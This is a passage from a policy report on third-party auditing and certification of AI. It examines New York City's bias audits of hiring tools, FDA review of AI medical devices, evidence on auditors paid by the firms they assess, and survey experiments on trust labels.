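In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for the audits. The researchers listed employers that had recently hired Cornell graduates, leading internship providers, and employers identified in a pilot search, then removed companies far from New York. They drew 391 employers at random from the remaining 511. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages as a job seeker might. The researchers then checked every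 document the students had recorded and emailed the employers to ask what the search had missed.

The team found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The list included employers that the team already knew had published audits, so the share among employers in general may have been lower.

The study found no published audit for about 95% of these employers, but it can't establish how many of them broke the law. Some may not use such a tool, or may have decided that their tool falls outside the definition. Some may have posted the audit where nobody found it, or sent their notices by email. Others may be breaking the law because they don't know about it, are still looking for an auditor, or have paid for an audit and kept the result private. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance",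 meaning that an outsider can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the others should have.

Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One wrote that it used these tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs. The law affected that employer's hiring, but this does not necessarily benefit applicants, because nobody has to publish impact ratios for human recruiters.

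Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. But employers have a strong reason to withhold bad results, since publication could help an applicant sue. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the results. Some also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below 0.8. They were drawing on experience rather than data, but their account is consistent with employers publishing mainly favourable audits.

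### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over more than a year collecting every audit they could find. By November 2024 they had 44 reports from 31 employers and vendors. These contained 116 audits, each covering a particular tool for a particular position. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500.

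In this larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This could be consistent with the earlier study, because a single audit contains many ratios. The nine low ratios Wright and colleagues found could have come from as many as nine of their 13 distinct reports.

A single low ratio does not show that a tool is biased. Suppose an unbiased tool selects 25% of every group in the long run. In a group of 50 applicants, it has about a 16% chance of selecting fewer than ten, which gives a ratio below 0.8 when compared with a large group selected at 25%. With ten such groups, the chance of at least one low ratio is about 83%. Auditors who combine sex and race create many small groups, so they should expect some false alarms.

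Missing information is a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several audits most hadn't. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change each ratio. Suppose the CV screener shortlists 180 of 1,000 women and 25% of men, and another 300 applicants did not give their sex. If all 300 were women and the tool rejected them all, women's selection rate would be 180 / 1,300, or 13.8%, and the ratio would be 0.55. If it shortlisted them all, the ratio would be 1.48. Under extreme assumptions like these, 70% of the published ratios that the researchers could check might be below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure was 28%.

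The law allows audits to use "test data" instead of data on real applicants when an employer has too little historical data, and 16% of the reports relied on it. At least one auditor produced the scores with a random number generator. An audit of random scores will find roughly equal treatment however biased the real tool is.

The auditors also calculated the ratios differently. Dividing by the highest group's rate cannot produce a ratio above 1, but 54% of the audits contained one, usually because the auditor had chosen a different comparison group. The audits were therefore not comparable, even though the formula is short. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules leave auditors even more discretion over how they gain access to the algorithm and how they choose and interpret evidence.

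An employer may also use an audit based on data pooled from several employers, sometimes with little or none of its own. Pooling gives larger samples, but it can hide bias in particular jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 White applicants apply for warehouse jobs, and the same numbers apply for finance jobs. If a tool selects 60% of Black and 40% of White applicants for the warehouse jobs, but 20% of Black and 40% of White applicants for the finance jobs, the overall selection rates are equal and the pooled impact ratio is 1, although the ratio for the finance jobs alone is 0.5.

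Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found the same kind of masking in real data. They obtained records of about 4 million applications to 156 employers from pymetrics, a vendor whose software recommends applicants based on how they play a set of online games. The software recommended 52.5% of Black and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is well above the 0.8 threshold the researchers used for disadvantage. They then analysed each position separately, counting a disadvantage only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for testing hundreds of positions. By this standard, 10.6% of the 772 positions with enough data disadvantaged Black applicants. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to these positions.

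The records date from 2018 to 2022, before the law applied, so they don't measure its effect. About 60% of applicants had also not stated their race. The records still show that an audit can be arithmetically correct and miss bias. Bana notes in Dunham's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026) that earlier research had averaged results across all the positions a vendor screened for.

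For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners working with the law and concluded that it had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Auditors said they had trouble getting the data they needed, and worried that the loose rules would let less scrupulous competitors choose whichever data looked best. The auditors would gain from stricter rules that brought them more clients, but the published audits support their complaints. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, says in its summary of this research that only around 20 employers have published audits.

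### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, relied mainly on complaints. This was unlikely to work well, because applicants who never learn that software rejected them have no reason to complain.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the review called the enforcement system "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department. The department had found one problem when it reviewed 32 companies' published audits, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems when they reviewed the same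 32.

These were potential problems, not proven violations, and one company may have had several, but the gap is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) adds that the department received very few complaints and did not check whether its intake system was working. The foundation warns employers that little enforcement does not mean low risk, because a structured review can find breaches that no applicant would notice.

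The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools. A demonstration could help with null compliance, because an official who watches a recruiter work can judge how much weight the recruiter gives the score.

WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, reports that the department has since gained a larger budget, more staff, and a new research and analytics division, and that its commissioner has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

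Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York's framework but requires notices instead of bias audits. Courts there may consider an employer's testing for bias when they judge a discrimination claim, which gives employers a reason to test and to show a court the results. New York's rules, by contrast, can make publishing results riskier than withholding them. Connecticut employers can also keep their results private until somebody sues.

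### AI medical devices

Medical devices face a much stricter check. In the United States, they generally can't go on sale until the FDA has cleared or approved them. Because a regulator makes that decision rather than a third-party certifier, the American record provides no direct evidence about accredited assessment bodies, but it does show which problems can remain after an outside review.

Nearly all AI-enabled medical devices reach the American market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. According to *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, this doesn't require a prospective test on people. The older product may have gone through the same procedure, so weak evidence for one device can support a chain of later ones. The De Novo procedure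 requires the maker of a novel device to show that it is safe and effective without relying on equivalence to an existing product.

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) reports that radiology accounts for 78% of the cleared devices. The 1,354 devices not tested on patient outcomes may still work. Software that measures a tumour, for example, can be accurate even if nobody has studied whether using it helps patients live longer. But accuracy on stored images doesn't guarantee that patients benefit, because that also depends on what doctors do with the output.

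Recalls provide evidence about how devices perform after clearance. The study of early recalls checked every AI-enabled device the FDA had cleared against the agency's recall database. It used the FDA's public summaries to sort the devices into those with no reported clinical validation, those tested on existing data and those tested in a prospective trial. A manufacturer that ran a trial but left it out of the summary would therefore count as having no evidence.

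*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2026 cohort study, found that few AI devices had been formally withdrawn from the market. Missing information on clinical performance studies was one of the factors most strongly associated with a higher risk of voluntary recall. The study suggests that review before sale may not fully capture how much conditions vary in real clinics.

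That is plausible, but recalls are an imperfect measure of harm. A recall can mean a software correction rather than the withdrawal of a product. Doctors have more chances to discover a fault in a product used by a thousand hospitals than in a product used by ten, and a manufacturer that monitors its product carefully may recall it more often than a careless competitor. The association could also partly reflect differences between types of device. The association is a good reason to ask for clinical evidence before sale, but it doesn't show how many recalls that evidence would have prevented.

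In Europe, a notified body reviews most AI medical software, so European records would be more relevant to third-party assessment than American ones. But much less of the review is public. Notified bodies keep their assessment reports confidential, and the law requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices. Most diagnostic software is in lower classes. Researchers therefore can't easily sort European devices by the evidence the notified body saw, as the American analysis did. The shortage of reviewers that Team-NB warned about is not much evidence of the quality of the reviews.

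### The missing comparison group

Records like these can show how many employers published an audit, what the audits left out, and which devices failed after clearance. To find out whether the checks reduced discrimination or injuries, researchers need to estimate what would have happened without the checks.

Comparing an employer's audits over time is not enough to show whether its results have changed. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 reports to follow only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023. Employers that stopped publishing may have dropped their tools, ignored the law or disliked their results. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the year before, so an unchanged ratio might only mean that the auditor had analysed much the same applicants twice.

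A better study would follow employers inside and outside New York City from before July 2023. Suppose, with invented figures, that the average impact ratio for women rose from 0.75 to 0.85 in the city and from 0.76 to 0.82 elsewhere. The ratio rose by 0.06 without the law, so the estimated effect of the law is the remaining 0.04 of the city's 0.10 rise. That estimate could be too low, because a vendor that fixes its model for New York clients may give everyone the new version. Vendors' records, like those from pymetrics, could supply the figures from before the law, but researchers would need similar access for the years since.

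The comparison is harder for medical devices, because every device legally on sale has passed whatever review the law required. Comparing devices reviewed under 510(k) with those reviewed under De Novo would mostly compare familiar products with novel ones.

New York could still learn from its new enforcement effort by choosing employers for inspection at random, much as Singapore could allocate sandbox places by lottery. The department would need to collect impact ratios directly from both inspected and uninspected employers, because those with the worst results are the least likely to post them.

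## Field experiments and failures: what happens when the assessed firm pays

New York's law bars bias auditors from having a financial stake in the employer, but the employer still picks and pays the auditor. Vendors that want an AI management certificate and makers of biometric software that need a notified body also choose and pay their assessors. Outsiders can rarely repeat an AI assessment, so it is hard to study whether this arrangement distorts the results. The best evidence comes from studies of polluting factories, supply chains, websites and workplace safety.

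### When leniency pays

Suppose a certifier audits the CV-screener vendor and concludes that it should fail. If the certifier says so, the vendor will go elsewhere, and the certifier will lose €20,000 of repeat business. If it passes the vendor and somebody finds out, it will lose €200,000. With a probability p of detection, leniency pays on average when

p × €200,000 < €20,000, so p < 10%.

Reputation can move this limit in either direction. A scandal might drive away other clients, which makes leniency riskier, but vendors may hear that the certifier is lenient and bring it new business. Liability adds €1 million to the expected loss in the last row of the table, where rejected applicants can sue for €2 million and have a 50% chance of winning once the wrongful pass comes to light.

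| Situation | Gain from leniency | Expected loss if detected | Leniency pays if the chance of detection is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat business only | €20,000 | €200,000 | 10% |
| A scandal also drives away clients worth €300,000 | €20,000 | €500,000 | 4% |
| Leniency also attracts two new clients worth €20,000 each | €60,000 | €500,000 | 12% |
| Applicants can also sue | €60,000 | €1,500,000 | 4% |

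Most auditors would probably refuse to pass a client they knew should fail, regardless of the financial incentive. Financial pressure matters more in borderline cases, such as whether a missing fairness check is a major or a minor nonconformity. The chance of detecting a lenient audit may also be very low for a CV screener, since few rejected applicants learn how the software ranked them.

### The experiment in Gujarat

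Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Under the normal rules, the plant hires and pays a private audit firm, which visits three times a year and measures pollutants in the plant's air and water emissions. Audit teams need technical qualifications and a new licence every two years. An audit firm may audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off firms that file false reports.

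These safeguards did not work well. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost around 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different system (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly placed about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions under new rules for two years. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

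Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the work and left a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks of the original reading. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

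Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, and that 73% had readings between 75% and 100% of the limit. When the colleges measured the same chimneys, 59% exceeded the limit and only 19% were in that range. If plants had been aiming to comply by a small margin, the colleges' readings would have shown the same cluster just below the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

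The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by 80%, to about 5% of readings. Duflo and colleagues found that audit firms working under both systems at once reported more violations at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, including those that had never submitted an audit report. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary between plants) lower under the new rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. It shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of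 readings, although they had good reason to think those readings were genuine.

The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. It rose so little because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions and many remained over the limit. These plants had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 50% over.

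The researchers tested the reforms as a package, so the results don't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They argue that some of the reforms would fail alone. An auditor could accept a higher fee without reporting more accurately if nobody repeated the readings, and a randomly assigned auditor would still skip measurements if the fee didn't cover them.

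Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300. The cost estimate omits some of what plants spent to cut pollution. The trial also lasted only two years, and auditors might eventually learn to collude with the people who repeat their measurements.

### What makes auditors report more problems

Fashion brands and other multinational companies commission audits of working conditions at their suppliers' factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 such audits from one large auditing firm, covering almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. It compared audits of the same supplier at different times and adjusted for other differences, such as audit team size. The average audit found 6.5 violations.

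| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations reported |
|---|---|
| Supplier or its agent pays, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
| Team includes someone who has audited the supplier before | 4% fewer |
| Best-trained member has taken one more training course | 2% more |
| Team has both men and women, instead of only men | 7% more |
| Team has only women, instead of only men | About 5% more |

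More experienced teams also reported more violations, though each extra year added less than the one before. Auditors' graduate degrees made no clear difference. If the same holds for AI, ISO/IEC 42006's requirement of 24 hours of audit training may matter more than its requirement of a university-level education.

An 8% drop is much smaller than the distortion in Gujarat. The auditing firm in this study was one of the largest in the world and had a reputation to protect. It may have kept closer control of its staff. The study doesn't show whether auditors missed the extra violations or saw them and left them out. No one repeated the audits, so a team that reported more violations was not necessarily more accurate.

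The figure for payment needs more caution than the figures for the teams. The firm told Short and colleagues that it assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, so it was unlikely to send particular kinds of team to worse factories. But nobody randomised who paid, and a buyer might pay for an audit because it already suspects a problem.

### Who seeks a certificate

Certification can also go wrong because of who applies. Untrustworthy companies have the most to gain from a certificate of trustworthiness, so if the certifier does little checking, they may apply more often than honest ones. Economists call this adverse selection.

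Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, looked for adverse selection among about half a million popular websites. Some displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe or BBBOnLine, two organisations that charged websites for certification. To find out which sites were safe, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software gave each sign-up form a new email address and counted the junk mail that arrived. It also installed the programs it found and scanned for spyware.

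SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the sites with a TRUSTe seal as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without one. A seal should increase a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. By Edelman's counts, 0.17% of trustworthy sites and 0.38% of untrustworthy ones had the TRUSTe seal, so a visitor who saw it should have become slightly more suspicious. The difference remained when Edelman compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

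TRUSTe relied heavily on what applicants said about themselves. It said that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything. In a reply to an early version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) called its process rigorous, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both statements could be true without contradicting Edelman's results, because a site can correct its privacy policy and still send hundreds of emails a week.

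The best defence of TRUSTe is that its seal covered privacy practices and didn't limit how much email a site could send, so SiteAdvisor was partly measuring something TRUSTe had never promised. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argues that visitors read the seal as a general sign of good conduct. His study also doesn't show that getting a seal made any site worse.

BBBOnLine examined applicants more thoroughly, and only three of its 287 certified sites (1%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of uncertified sites. The difference could be due to chance, since a random group of 287 sites would do as well about 7% of the time. Among sites with sign-up forms or downloads, the estimate for BBBOnLine was unfavourable, though that could also be due to chance. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants and later closed to new ones, apparently because so few sites had joined.

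Workplace safety certificates have a better record. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, studied OHSAS 18001, a management-system standard that ISO 45001 has since replaced. They combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, and matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones.

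Viswanathan and colleagues then compared how injury figures changed in the two groups. They estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20% overall, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%. Workplaces that were already safer were also more likely to seek certification, the opposite of what happened with TRUSTe.

This is a strong study for a question that nobody has tested with a randomised trial, but matching can't rule out every other explanation. For example, a company might hire a new safety manager who applies for the certificate and also makes the changes that prevent injuries. *The consequences of ISO 45001* (Joo and Baek, 2023) compared matched pairs of certified and uncertified workplaces in a 2021 South Korean survey. The certified workplaces had better internal conditions for safety, but the numbers of injuries and deaths did not differ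 significantly. A survey from a single year can't show whether certified workplaces had improved, so the American result deserves more weight. That result suggests that certification can be useful even when the certified company pays.

### Breast implants with the wrong silicone

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) secretly used cheap industrial silicone in its breast implants. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received PIP implants before they came off the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit*. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified that the implants met European safety rules.

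TÜV Rheinland inspected PIP's process for manufacturing breast implants. It argued in its defence that checking the implants themselves had never been its job (Medical Xpress, *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare*, 2015). An auditor who sees only the process depends on the company's records and on what staff choose to show, and PIP was deceiving its auditors.

French courts disagreed about whether the notified body should have noticed. In 2013, a commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable and ordered it to pay about $3,300 to each of the women in the case. CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision* explains that these were initial payments, pending expert assessments of the full damage. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV Rheinland in 2015, which meant that hundreds of women might have to return the money.

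In a case brought by a German woman, the EU Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to test devices, examine business records or visit unannounced. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps necessary to meet their obligations. The court left the conditions for liability to national law. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2017) questioned whether the judgment had increased uncertainty.

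France's highest court threw out the Aix-en-Provence ruling in October 2018, as reported in Reuters' *Top court rules against German certifier in French breast implant case* (2018). According to Jones Day (2019), another law firm, the court reasoned that TÜV Rheinland's side should have investigated further because it had said that it checked PIP's records of raw materials. It might then have discovered that PIP had bought far too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it sold.

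TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021) reports that the court dismissed the claims of many plaintiffs, notably over implants from before September 2006. Other appeal courts reached very different decisions in 2021, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023). The litigation was still continuing in May 2023, when the highest court delivered four more decisions, 13 years after the implants came off the market.

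These rulings do not show that TÜV Rheinland overlooked the fraud to keep a client. The case is better evidence that an assessor can miss a serious defect if it examines the process and not the product. Comparing purchases with sales would have been much cheaper than testing implants. An auditor of the CV screener could similarly compare the vendor's computing bills with the number of fairness tests the vendor says it ran.

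Mezher (2017) notes in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* that the scandal heavily influenced the EU's new medical device rules. Notified bodies must now make unannounced visits to manufacturers and test samples. Annex VII of the AI Act doesn't require unannounced visits.

### The allegations against Delve

In 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, an American start-up that sells software for obtaining compliance certificates, of fabricating evidence for information-security audits and sending customers to audit firms that approved reports without properly checking them (IANS, *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance*, 2026). Delve disputes the allegations. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, it attributes the similarities between its customers' reports to standard industry templates. Several customers, including the AI company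 Lovable, have announced that they are moving to competitors.

The allegations remain unproven and concern security audits, not assessments of AI systems. IANS notes that if the certificates prove flawed, the companies that relied on them may face the legal consequences. An AI vendor that uses compliance software should therefore choose its own auditor and check that the auditor collects some evidence directly.

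### Which findings carry over to AI

AI vendors also choose and pay their assessors, so they create the same conflict of interest, but the effect is probably not the same size as in Gujarat. Auditors there sold reports for less than the cost of the measurements, and before the experiment hardly anyone repeated their work to check it. Accredited AI certifiers get more scrutiny, at least of their procedures.

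Repeat checks worked in Gujarat because both teams measured the same pollutants in the same places by the same method. Two laboratories could run matching tests of face recognition, but not yet of a CV screener's fairness, because there is no agreed way to measure it. AI is easier to recheck than a factory in one respect, because a vendor can keep the tested version of its model unchanged for a second laboratory to check months later, whereas a plant's emissions can change between visits.

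The dirtiest plants changed their behaviour in response to accurate reports because the regulator punished them. New York's bias audits have no pass mark and, until recently, had little enforcement. More honest auditors might therefore have produced more accurate figures there without changing how employers hire.

The American study of workplace safety is the closest parallel to certification under ISO/IEC 42001, since both involve standards for a company's processes. But an employer notices when a worker gets hurt and usually bears some of the cost, while the vendor of a CV screener may never hear about a good applicant whom its software ranked too low. Certification could therefore have a smaller effect on AI than on workplace safety, unless the scheme requires the vendor to measure such errors.

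### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to stop vendors from choosing and paying their assessors. A public authority could collect a fee from every vendor and assign the assessors itself, so that assessors could no longer gain a €20,000 fee by being lenient. If 100 vendors needed audits at €20,000 each, the authority would have to collect €2 million plus administrative costs. It would also have to draw from a list of qualified assessors for each kind of system, because purely random assignment might send a specialist in medical images to assess a CV screener. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to get to know the client.

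Under the amended AI Act, the Commission picks the notified body for the few systems that the AI Office handles, but the provider still pays.

Repeat checks would be easier to introduce because vendors could keep their assessors. Rechecking 20 of the 100 audits at €10,000 each would add €200,000, or 10%, to the total cost. In the simplest version of the incentive calculation, a 20% chance of a recheck that always exposes a wrongful pass would cost a lenient certifier €40,000 on average, twice what it gains. If rechecks exposed only half of the wrongful passes they covered, the average loss would equal the gain. The recheckers must not compete with the assessors for clients. The Gujarat experiment doesn't show that rechecks would be enough without the other reforms.

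Rotation and training are cheaper still. *Monitoring the Monitors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014) uses the supply-chain results to argue for both, and against letting companies pay their own auditors. Rotation takes time, because a new auditor has to learn how the company works. Rotation alone also can't do much, since Gujarat's auditors already had to leave a plant after three years.

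Liability would make certifiers pay for careless work. Edelman suggests holding them liable when they fall short of a reasonable standard of care. At the time of the study, TRUSTe told users in its terms not to rely on its certifications, and BBBOnLine disclaimed liability. Certifiers would probably respond with higher fees and might turn away unusual products, including some useful ones. The threat is also weak if the certifier is small. A firm with only €500,000 to lose can't pay €1.5 million, so the limit in the last row of the table would go back up from 4% to 12%. Compulsory insurance would help victims, but it would deter leniency only if insurers charged careless certifiers more. Victims may also have to wait many years for a final decision, as in the PIP case.

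Edelman also proposes that certifiers publish the complaints they receive, or that regulators collect and count them. This costs little, but it works only if people know that something went wrong. Publishing full assessment reports would reveal more, and some assessors embedded at frontier AI companies plan to do so within limits. But companies would have to give up some confidentiality, and if certification is voluntary, those with the most to hide might not apply.

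Outsiders whom the assessed firm doesn't pay could provide another check. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, want researchers, journalists and civil society organisations to audit AI systems after release. They reserve the term "third-party" for auditors who have no contract with the developer, which would exclude every certifier the developer pays. They warn that paid auditors risk "audit washing", in which an audit that suits the client's interests makes a system look more trustworthy than it is.

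However, independent auditors need access to the systems. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, gives approved researchers access to data from the largest platforms and search engines. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the AI Act has no equivalent, and call for access to data and models at least for high-risk systems. They think it is not enough to test a system only by sending it inputs and observing the outputs.

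Such access could expose trade secrets and the personal data in training sets, so somebody would have to vet the auditors and run secure facilities for them. These groups also choose their own targets and often have little money. They could investigate a CV screener after complaints, but they could hardly check every monthly release. They would usually start after the software had ranked thousands of applicants.

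## Surveys: what people read into certificates and whether enough assessors exist

Researchers and journalists may read a full assessment report, but a job applicant ranked by the CV screener will see at most a logo. Several teams have studied how such logos affect people's trust in AI. Governments and trade associations have tried to work out whether there are enough competent assessors to carry out the assessments behind them.

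### A Swiss label for digital services

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) tested the Digital Trust Label, a real label owned by the Swiss Digital Initiative, a foundation. To earn it, a service has to pass an audit against 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and "fair user interaction". The foundation designed the label for digital services in general, not specifically for AI.

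The researchers interviewed 12 people who had heard of AI but didn't work with it, then surveyed 302 Swiss adults who matched the population by age and gender. Each respondent picked one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison). For each use, they rated their trust in the AI and willingness to use it from 0 to 100. After reading about the label, they rated the same two uses again, assuming the AI had earned the label.

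| Average rating | Without label | With label | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | 9.1 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 | 8.4 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | 6.6 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.1 | 4.6 |

The label helped more where the stakes were high, but people still trusted a labelled high-stakes system less than an unlabelled low-stakes one. For hiring, which only 66 people had chosen, willingness rose from 36 to 64 (probably medians) with the label.

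The same people gave both sets of ratings, and there was no control group. Participants had just read a page about the label and could have guessed what the researchers hoped to find, so part of the increase may come from people trying to give the answer they thought was wanted. The label's owner contributed 2,500 Swiss francs towards the survey sample, although the researchers state that they designed and analysed the study independently.

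About 81% of respondents preferred an AI system with a label, but only 55% agreed that this label addressed their concerns about AI. In the interviews, the label reassured people about privacy and data protection. It included no information about performance, and one interviewee wanted to know whether the AI was right 99% of the time or 80%. Some interviewees feared that a label without such figures would encourage "blind trust".

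Some of the label's wording was also unclear. Eleven of the 12 interviewees understood "security" roughly as the label defines it, but only two correctly understood "fair user interaction", which covers matters such as equal treatment of users and price discrimination. An applicant who saw that heading on a CV screener could easily think somebody had measured the shortlisting gap.

About 49% of respondents said the government should award a label, 37% said a non-governmental organisation should, and 5% said a company should. But it was a company, Schellman, that certified AWS and Anthropic.

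### Newer experiments

Later results are mixed. In a preregistered online study, *In seal we trust*, Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) found that seals generally did not affect trust, but that trust increased among participants who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, although they understood those seals least.

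de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, found a clear effect in three experiments. They assigned people at random to see a label or not, which removes the main weakness of the Swiss survey. Participants imagined applying for a job through MyJob, a fictional AI system that decides whom to invite for an interview, and rated it on seven-point scales.

In the first experiment, with 128 people, the label raised the intention to use such a system by 1.1 points. In the second, with 232 people, a similar label raised it by 2.2 points. Both experiments recruited participants through social media and direct messages. The third experiment's estimate deserves the most weight. It had 846 participants, mostly in Britain, with quotas for age, gender and ethnicity. The label raised their average intention from 3.4, which indicates mild reluctance, to 4.0, the middle of the scale.

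Listing seven requirements for trustworthy AI on the label increased trust further. High stakes made no difference, unlike in the Swiss study. The results may differ because the Swiss respondents rated the low-stakes uses quite highly from the start, which left less room for improvement.

The third experiment also tested whether one product's label harms its competitors. People who had seen a labelled system rated a different, unlabelled system about 0.3 points lower on intention to use than people who had seen no label. This may overstate the effect in a real market, because the researchers told participants that the second system had not received a label, which sellers don't ordinarily advertise. *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2025) found that people have an intermediate level of trust in a product when it has no label describing its data security and privacy.

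A label may also matter less once people have used the product. In *Certified But Imperfect*, a 2026 experiment summarised by the AI vendor OwnYourAI, 644 people worked with an AI system that identifies bacterial infestation. Certification at first raised their trust and made them less vigilant, but these effects shrank after they had used the system. This is reassuring for tools whose mistakes users see quickly, but a CV screener's mistakes mostly stay hidden, so experience may not correct misplaced initial trust.

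Who issues the certificate also matters for medical AI. MLO's *Factors influencing public confidence in AI-driven healthcare* (2026) reports on a survey in which 3,000 American adults chose between medical visits whose features the researchers varied. According to EndoAI (2026), certification by a local hospital counted for much less than federal approval or national certification. People were about 12% more likely to prefer a visit when the system's training data represented the US population than when they had no information about the data. But they were not less likely to prefer a visit when the data came disproportionately from White, male and wealthy patients, which is a problem for any label meant to reveal weaknesses.

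### Trust and trustworthiness

MyJob's label raised people's trust even though MyJob is fictional and so nobody had assessed it. Pfeuffer (2026) distinguishes an AI system's perceived trustworthiness from its actual trustworthiness and notes that the two can differ. The experiments measure perceived trustworthiness. Whether the extra trust benefits people depends on which systems get the label.

Suppose that 60% of the CV screeners on the market are good (the figures in this example are invented). The table shows how much an employer could learn from a label issued by each of three certifiers.

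| Certifier | Good tools that have the label | Bad tools that have the label | Share of labelled tools that are good | Share of unlabelled tools that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% | 40% | 75% | 33% |
| Does no real checking | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Lax, and attracts bad vendors | 40% | 80% | 43% | 82% |

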